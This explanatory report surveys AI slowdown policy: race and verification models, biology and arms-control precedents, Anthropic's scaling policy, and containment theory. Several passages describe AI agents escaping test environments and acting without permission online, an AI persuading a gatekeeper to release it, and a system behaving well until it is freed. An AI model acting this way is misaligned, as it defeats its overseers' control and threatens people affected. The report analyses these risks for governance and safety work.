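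Bostrom counts only people already alive, and leaves future generations for later work. Including them changes the answer greatly, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few years would affect them little. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile from this wider point of view if it makes extinction less likely. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

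Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the years are distributed among people. If 97% of people died and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly better than the present 40, but almost nobody would choose that outcome. Some of Bostrom's later models give less weight to each extra year in an already long life. This makes longer waits worthwhile, but launching early is still the best choice in these models when the risk is low.

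Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. If so, a calculation that assumes they want to maximise their years of life misrepresents them. Haggstrom also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't mention. Unlike a patient deciding whether to have surgery, a few companies and governments would be making this choice for everyone.

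A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison as a general case for going faster, even though the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a complicated ethical question and that its viewpoint is not the one he would endorse overall.

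## Rival states, verification and secret projects

A country that slows down alone stays ahead only until its nearest rival catches up. For the United States, that rival is China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would take about twelve months to catch up. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and think an American pause might gain around six months. All of these figures are judgements rather than measurements.

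The estimates may differ because a lead and a catch-up time are easy to confuse. A six-month lead means that Chinese developers can now do what American developers could do six months ago, partly because they learned from the Americans. If the Americans stopped, the Chinese would have less and less to learn from them and would have to do the last part of the work themselves, which is slower.

### How progress spreads

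Rivals can distil any model that a company sells access to by training their own model on its answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce those answers from scratch. They can also learn methods from published research. Stealing a model is the most sudden route, because they get the whole model at once.

Gan treats all of this as one steady process, called diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the gap in capability each month. If the leader halted, diffusion alone would close about 47% of the gap in six months and 72% in a year, but never all of it, so the follower's own research has to cover the rest. For a six-month lead to be consistent with a twelve-month catch-up time, about 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. In a simpler version of the calculation, the share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

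If the true share is anywhere in that range, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. In the simpler version, if the leader keeps to a steady, reduced speed that is still faster than the follower could reach by its own research, the follower ends up moving at the same speed a little way behind. Kokotajlo concludes that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

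The argument depends on good security. Theft could wipe out the whole lead in a day, however slowly the leader was moving, so a steady trickle of ideas describes it poorly. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion of ideas also lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip export restrictions, adds 1.5 months.

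### When one country's rules raise the risk

A slowdown gives the follower time to catch up, and then two countries are running dangerous systems instead of one. Gan tested several rules for the leader while the follower raced at full speed. In the first column of results below, the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches top-expert-dominating AI, perhaps because that country uses it to stop the other's project. In the second, the danger lasts until both countries reach it.

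| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses only older models for AI research (a lag) | 87% | 97% |
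| Keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The lag and the ceiling would both reduce the risk from the leader's systems if it had no rival. With a rival, they raise total risk, because most of the delay comes near the end and the rival catches up just as its own models become most dangerous. The 5% and 25% shares do much better, and they match the example Lifland and colleagues gave for minimum compute shares.

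These results are a reason to be wary of a law that relies on a lag alone. SB 27 combines a lag with a cap on research compute, a combination Gan didn't test. The second column is more discouraging, because the risk there never falls below 86%. If the first country to finish can't or won't stop the second country, the second has to slow down as well.

### What inspectors could detect

Two rival states will only slow down together if each can tell whether the other is cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends starting with chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments can track the chips from the factory. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and several medium-sized ones can train a model together over a network.

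| Method | What it detects | Main weakness | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips that go missing | Misses chips that nobody declared | Immediately |
| Chips report their own location | Chips that have moved | A stolen key lets a cheat fake the location | After chips become harder to tamper with |
| Inspectors check records of what chips did | Time spent on undeclared work | Needs computers that both sides trust | After years of development |
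| A secure processor watches each chip | Work that doesn't match the declaration | A well-funded state may defeat it | One version in perhaps two years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and banned research | People may lie or be too frightened to talk | Immediately |

A chip reports its location by answering signals from servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Checking records takes more effort. A data centre logs the work of every chip, and inspectors rerun a sample of it to see whether they get the same result. They then add up the unexplained hours. The data centre passes if there are too few for a large training run.

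Governments could also make large training runs impractical. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the huge amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The method should work less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing text, just as it does for customers.

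Interviews and whistleblowers are the only methods in the table that can detect research that needs few chips. Barnett found that a quarter of the innovations in his catalogue took almost no computation, so the other methods would miss a lot of research.

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods need years of development, but that giving inspectors access can often replace them. An inspector who can enter a data centre at any time has less need of a tamper-proof chip. They therefore think verification is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon. Governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites.

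### Secret projects

Plan A says that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. It projects that the first verification hardware will cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

In the branch of their scenario where China cheats, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the project has about a two-hundredth of the world's research compute. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would need about fourteen years to do what an open effort using the rest of that compute could do in one. This fits the authors' estimate of somewhat more than ten years.

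However, because Plan A makes all AI research public, a secret team would also learn from everyone else. Plan A would limit this help by having the open projects improve mainly through more compute, which a secret project can't copy, and less through better algorithms. Critics reply that researchers might still publish a method so efficient that a secret project would need only modest hardware, and then counting chips would achieve little. Plan A's authors think inspectors would very likely discover a project of this size, but they remain substantially uncertain about secret projects and disagreed about them among themselves.

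How much a cheater gains depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Under Plan A, legal AI keeps improving for years, so a cheater with 500,000 chips would still be far behind. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, development stops, and the same chips could in principle reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. A long halt therefore needs much better detection than a slowdown does.

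### How long an agreement could last

A joint pause is better than a pause by the leader mainly because it can last longer. In Gan's model, twelve months of pausing and safety research by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, hardly better than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But if the leader pauses alone for longer than that, the follower overtakes it. Together, the two countries can pause for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 6.7%. That figure again assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger. Otherwise the risk is 79%, because the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, still goes through its own takeoff period.

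Either country could secretly restart, and the other would then have to find out and restart too before it lost its position. The longer the pause lasts, the less time it has to do this, because both countries keep adding chips even though the gap in capability stays the same. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to reach the capability level at which the leader paused. A follower that waits a year before cheating needs 8.61 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.74.

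Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. In the model, each country values survival at 1 and complete control of what follows at 4. Each expects half of that control unless one side breaks away, so surviving with shared control is worth 3. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

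| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each country if both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Value of cheating without getting caught in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Value to each country if both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Chance of getting caught that makes cheating pointless | (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) | 32% |
| Expected detections needed before the follower catches up | −ln(1 − 0.32) | 0.383 |
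| Most monitoring that either country will buy | (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 27 | 0.0556 detections a month |
| Shortest catch-up time that still allows a deal | 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 | 6.89 months |

The figure of 27 is the cost of enough monitoring to catch a cheat once a month on average. After 18.9 months of pausing, catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

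Other changes matter almost as much. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also promise to do the same safety research, and inspectors can confirm that they do, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any deal unless monitoring gets cheaper.

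Gan chose these values for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. In the example, a 32% chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would buy at the assumed price. That price covers only resources, not the damage that foreign inspectors could do to a country's security.

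The shrinking catch-up time is a more general problem, and a serious one for Plan A, which pauses for five years while compute keeps growing. The AI Futures Project's drastic remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, which would remove most of the extra chips that make a late breakout so fast.

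### Would the United States and China agree?

In Gan's example, both countries prefer a monitored pause to a race. But racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race has no reason to stop. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about the dangers, but they are still racing.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Washington they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,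 Bessent says*).

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which people compare to the nuclear hotline, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also relies on each government to report its own accidents, so it won't expose a secret project. One side could still use it to ask about a suspicious data centre before assuming the worst.

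*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that none of this commits either country to slow down. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

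Xi sounds more willing. In Shenzhen he called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Such statements are easy to make, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in the other slowing down. The announced terms don't include inspections, and it is much less clear whether China would accept them.

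American chip policy could make a deal harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Such limits lengthen China's catch-up time, which helps the United States with or without an agreement. They also give China reason to suspect that a pause is meant to keep it behind. When Gan assumes that the leader would get 60% of control instead of half, both in a race and under a pause, the follower gains so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only 2.9 months.

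Bessent expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, which would give their experts practice in working together. Scher and Thiergart argue that good verification can encourage governments to sign an agreement, so the present lack of political will needn't be permanent. Even so, Plan A gives only a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

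An agreement between the United States and China would still leave out everyone else. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years unless the agreement applied worldwide. They expect that the two countries could together persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join.

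## Cases in which developers or governments held back

Scientists and governments have stopped risky research before, and two leading AI companies briefly stopped some of their own in 2026. These few cases show that restraint is possible and suggest what made it easier. They can't show how often it works, because people forget proposed moratoria that were never adopted, and AI companies can choose which of their pauses to announce. They also can't show whether a pause prevented a disaster, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

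### Two moratoria in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The request had no legal force. Berg later recalled that every scientist had observed the moratorium, though it dismayed many of them.

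The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, including the use of weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

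Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent, but conditions in that field were not much like those in frontier AI. Few laboratories knew the methods, most depended on public grants, and there were hardly any commercial products to delay. The scientists also had a fairly clear idea of how to contain the danger. AI companies, by contrast, have close rivals and enormous revenue at stake, and nobody knows how long alignment will take.

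The United States government imposed the second moratorium in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected about twenty projects, roughly half of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one by one.

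A funding pause is easy to enforce on researchers who need the money, but the pause on gain-of-function research didn't bind private laboratories or other countries. A similar pause would have limited effect on AI companies, which raise most of their money from investors and customers. Scientists and officials also kept arguing over which experiments the definition covered, and any regulator of "frontier AI research" would face the same problem. The end of the pause didn't settle the matter, and President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

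### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is closer to the deal the United States and China would need. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, and the inspections continued until 2001.

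In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, the two governments argued for five years, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The treaty had lasted 31 years, far longer than most plans for slowing AI would require. But the accusation didn't bring Russia back into compliance, so detecting a violation is only useful if the other side can do something about it.

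Inspections seem to matter a great deal to whether countries obey arms treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

Missiles, like AI chips, are physical objects that inspectors can count. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, including missiles on submarines and aircraft, so each could still deter the other. An agreement to halt frontier AI would require a much larger sacrifice, because each government would have to give up what it may consider the most valuable technology in the world.

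### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and said governments should impose one if companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

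No major laboratory announced such a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but the company kept improving GPT-4. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing.

The letter did not meet the third condition set out at the start, that a response must reach everyone who could build AGI. Each company would have had to stop without knowing whether the others had stopped. The letter may still have helped make AI risk a respectable subject for governments, although ChatGPT's success was already having that effect.

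### Anthropic's promise to pause

Six months after the letter, in September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Fortune (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone.

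The argument against stopping alone has some force, since a badly designed slowdown by the leader raises the total risk in Gan's model. But a year's pause for safety research can lower that risk sharply. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw the policy change as the end of Anthropic's experiment in restricting itself, leaving "no commitments, only statements of intent".

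That is slightly too strong, because the policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross a threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
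- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. In such a race, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

### A threshold the company may soon meet

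Anthropic has revised the threshold several times, most recently on 8 July 2026. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For the acceleration to count, capabilities must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, automation must plausibly be a large part of the cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

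Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, which Anthropic would have to see in a single year.

The July revision also settled how to treat cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI keeps it at its old speed, AI has doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the most natural forecast would be steady progress and not an explosion. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch recursive self-improvement, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the threshold is met. Anthropic admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize".

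Cotra reported in early November that Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it, because METR estimates that its progress has roughly doubled in speed.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself stop any training. Anthropic would have to let an outside reviewer examine its risk report if the public version left out important information. It would have to delay only in one of the two situations above. With OpenAI close behind, it would struggle to show that no competitor would soon have a similar model. Anthropic also decides whether it has crossed the threshold and can rewrite the policy with its board's approval.

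### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but both it and OpenAI stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn after AI agents acted without permission on the live internet. In some cases, the agents had first broken out of test environments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the first two pauses, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the third.

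| Developer | What it stopped | How long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Some training of advanced models | Two weeks | Improved security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, after its July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes |
| OpenAI, September | Training and running its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Blocked internet access and had AI agents test the defences |

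Anthropic's pause was only partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that on 1 September most reinforcement learning had resumed, while some high-risk training environments were still off. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Unlike a pause of fixed length, this requirement gave managers a commercial reason to finish the safety work.

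OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days if counted from the agent's escape on 20 September, as in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), or six days if counted from OpenAI's announcement on 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had needed a second pause within three months because the fixes from the first weren't good enough. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

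So companies will pause without a law, even under fierce competition, when something has visibly gone wrong. These pauses lasted days or weeks and were meant to repair security rather than slow the industry, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A loss of control might not be preceded by a small, embarrassing failure that warns companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

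### Restricted releases

Developers have been more willing to hold back products than research. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a preview of its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted defenders to have it first. Axios reported that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models more slowly or to chosen partners first. OpenAI also halted the release of its newest ChatGPT model over fears that it might go rogue, according to a video caption with Reuters' October story.

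Anthropic also limits what its models can do for some customers. The document it published with Claude Fable 5 in June describes restrictions on helping with frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). These restrictions may slow competitors that would otherwise use Claude for their research, so Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons for them.

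Restricting model releases gives defenders time to fix their software, but it has done little to slow frontier AI development. METR found that progress inside Anthropic sped up while releases were restricted.

### Building what it warns about

Critics often say that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. That criticism is harder to answer because Anthropic dropped its promise in February. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's account of its own history that commitments it was reluctant to break had been very good for safety, and writes, "I hate that we've given that up."

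The charge that Anthropic is racing is largely accurate, since it warns about recursive self-improvement and builds some of the most capable models. The dispute is over whether this makes the world safer. A company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals, and Anthropic would claim roughly this about itself.

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy with what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, talented people join because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. This works best for a leading company, although Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

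This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment. If rivals copy good behaviour, they might copy a pause too, but Anthropic argued in February that they would overtake it instead. Both can be true if companies copy only the precautions that are easy to adopt. In that case, the race to the top will produce more safety reports and better monitoring, but not a slowdown.

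### A delay with no accident behind it

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). No accident had prompted the delay. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). EconoTimes reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and planned to move more than 100 others, including some of its most senior leaders in capabilities research.

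Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work can continue during that time. The law that Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Neither step delays progress much. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, losing six full weeks of progress would make models' horizons about 23% shorter than they would otherwise be, and losing two weeks would make them about 8% shorter. The real effect is probably smaller, because the delay applies only to pretraining. Other research continues, and researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14 days.

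Moving senior researchers from making models more capable to making them safer may matter more than the dates. In Gan's model, delays reliably reduce risk only when they shift resources into safety research early.

OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, which the whole industry would adopt later. It would be much better evidence for Amodei's theory if OpenAI or Google delayed one of its own training runs without an accident forcing it to.

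## Containment in theory and in practice

Most of the pauses in 2026 gave engineers time to repair the barriers that contain their models. Containment appeals to companies because they can start immediately, without a treaty or a law, and keep improving their models behind the barriers. Whether containment would be enough depends on how well the barriers hold as the systems get stronger, and on how much of the world's AI is contained at all.

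### Four layers

The innermost layer is the sandbox. When a model works as an agent, it writes commands that a separate computer carries out, and the sandbox isolates that computer. The model usually runs on the developer's chips, so the sandbox limits the effects of the model's commands but does not protect the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that, by default, a sandbox for hacking tests have no outside connection except the one to the model, and that evaluators confirm this before every test.

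The next layer limits a model's access to the network and tools. Many tasks need some internet access, so engineers allow certain connections and block the rest. Since the summer, Anthropic has also run a program that watches for a model probing its environment or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Developers and governments can also limit who uses a model. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* reports that the company suspended both models for everyone in response. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The White House had already complained that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with direct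 ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that organisation's access without being threatened. A company can quickly cut off access to a model that runs on machines it controls, but it still has to choose the right customers in the first place.

All of this depends on protecting the model weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the other layers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted a stricter standard meant to make the weights harder to steal, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude 4 You*. In 2026 the company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Because the files are large, limiting the rate of outgoing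 data gives staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy.

No company is known to be safe from a determined state. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights described five levels of security and judged that the highest, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, was not yet achievable. Companies must now also guard against their own models. Anthropic lists the danger that its models could hack their way out of its systems alongside the older danger of theft.

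### Safe answers and useful answers

The classic arguments about containment are older than today's models. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions. This is about the most restricted AI that would still be worth building. The paper concludes that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

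An Oracle's danger comes from its answers, because people act on them. If it designs a drug or a power station, it affects the world as soon as somebody makes the drug or builds the station. Its owners could allow only yes-or-no answers, which would leave it much less room to influence anyone. Twenty such answers can pick one option out of about a million that people have already listed, but they can't convey a long proof or a computer program that nobody had thought of, which are what people would most want from a superintelligent Oracle.

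Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the argument to other kinds of AI. It divides methods of control into capability control and motivation selection, which *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises. Capability control limits what a system can do. Its owners might isolate it, make it depend on rewards that people hand out, run it on poor hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to give the system good goals, so that it doesn't need restraining. Capability control also limits the good a system can do. Sealing it off so completely that no information comes out would stop it from hurting anyone, but would also prevent it from helping to cure people.

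The trade-off is much milder when people can check an answer more easily than they can find it. A computer can verify a formal proof no matter who wrote it, so a sealed AI could do a great deal of mathematics at little risk. Alignment research is harder to check. A proposed method for making the next model safe might contain a subtle fault, and people may have no way to discover it except by building that model. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, relies on getting this kind of research from guarded systems.

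Bostrom also argued that good behaviour in isolation is weak evidence that a system is safe. A system whose goals depended on getting out would have reason to behave well until it was released. A long test without incidents is therefore better evidence of safety for a system too weak to plan this way than for one that can.

### The person at the gate

Somebody has to decide what leaves a sealed system, and a clever enough AI might persuade that person to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this idea with a game in 2002. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win by refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky won the first two games and one of three later ones, and never published the conversations.

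Five games with secret transcripts aren't enough to establish a success rate, and the gatekeepers had little at stake beyond money and pride. Still, the gatekeepers were sure beforehand that they could refuse, and some were wrong even against a human opponent. Several precautions would make a real gatekeeper harder to persuade. The rules could require two people to agree, bar both from talking to the system, and keep messages short. Each precaution would also make the system slower or less useful.

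Commercial pressure is probably a bigger threat to containment than an AI persuading people to release it. A company that keeps a very capable system isolated will have customers who want to use it, investors who paid for it, and rivals who are giving their own systems wide access to the outside world. Managers may end the isolation for ordinary business reasons, even if the AI never tries to persuade them. Stronger safeguards don't solve this problem, because the people who control them want to remove them.

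### A proof about harmful programs

Some people argue that containment is mathematically impossible, usually citing a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues that appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. The paper builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can always tell whether a program will halt or run for ever.

Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a procedure called Halt could always correctly predict whether a program will stop on a given input. Somebody could then write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary runs for ever if Halt predicts that the program will stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary receives its own text, it stops exactly when Halt predicts that it won't, so Halt must be wrong at least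 once.

Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would provide a way to build Halt:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anybody, and afterwards does something that certainly harms people.
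3. If *T* halts, the new program goes on to do the harm. If *T* runs for ever, it never gets that far.
4. Harm therefore answers "yes" about the new program exactly when *T* halts.
5. This would settle whether any program halts on any input, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

For example, *T* might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To determine whether the new program is harmful, the detector would have to settle whether such a number exists, and so resolve a conjecture from 1742.

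To extend the argument to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, and that at least one harmful action is available to it. Even one such machine is then as hard to predict as all programs together, because it might be asked to run any of them. No procedure can therefore let it act whenever the result would be harmless and stop it whenever the result would be harmful.

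### Why particular systems can still be contained

The theorem uses a very demanding definition of containment, under which a machine is containable only if the controller stops harmful actions and allows all others. A controller that blocks everything, or permits only a short list of approved actions, is easy to write and can keep people safe, but it doesn't meet the definition because it also stops many harmless actions. The proof assumes that *T* can run in isolation without affecting anyone. Read this way, the theorem is a precise version of the trade-off that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described: a controller can't be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive.

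Limiting how long a program runs also changes the problem. Suppose harm means a definite event, such as sending a message to an outside machine. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever do that, but developers can find out whether a program does so within its first million steps by running it in isolation for that long. They can also end a session after a fixed time and start the next one afresh.

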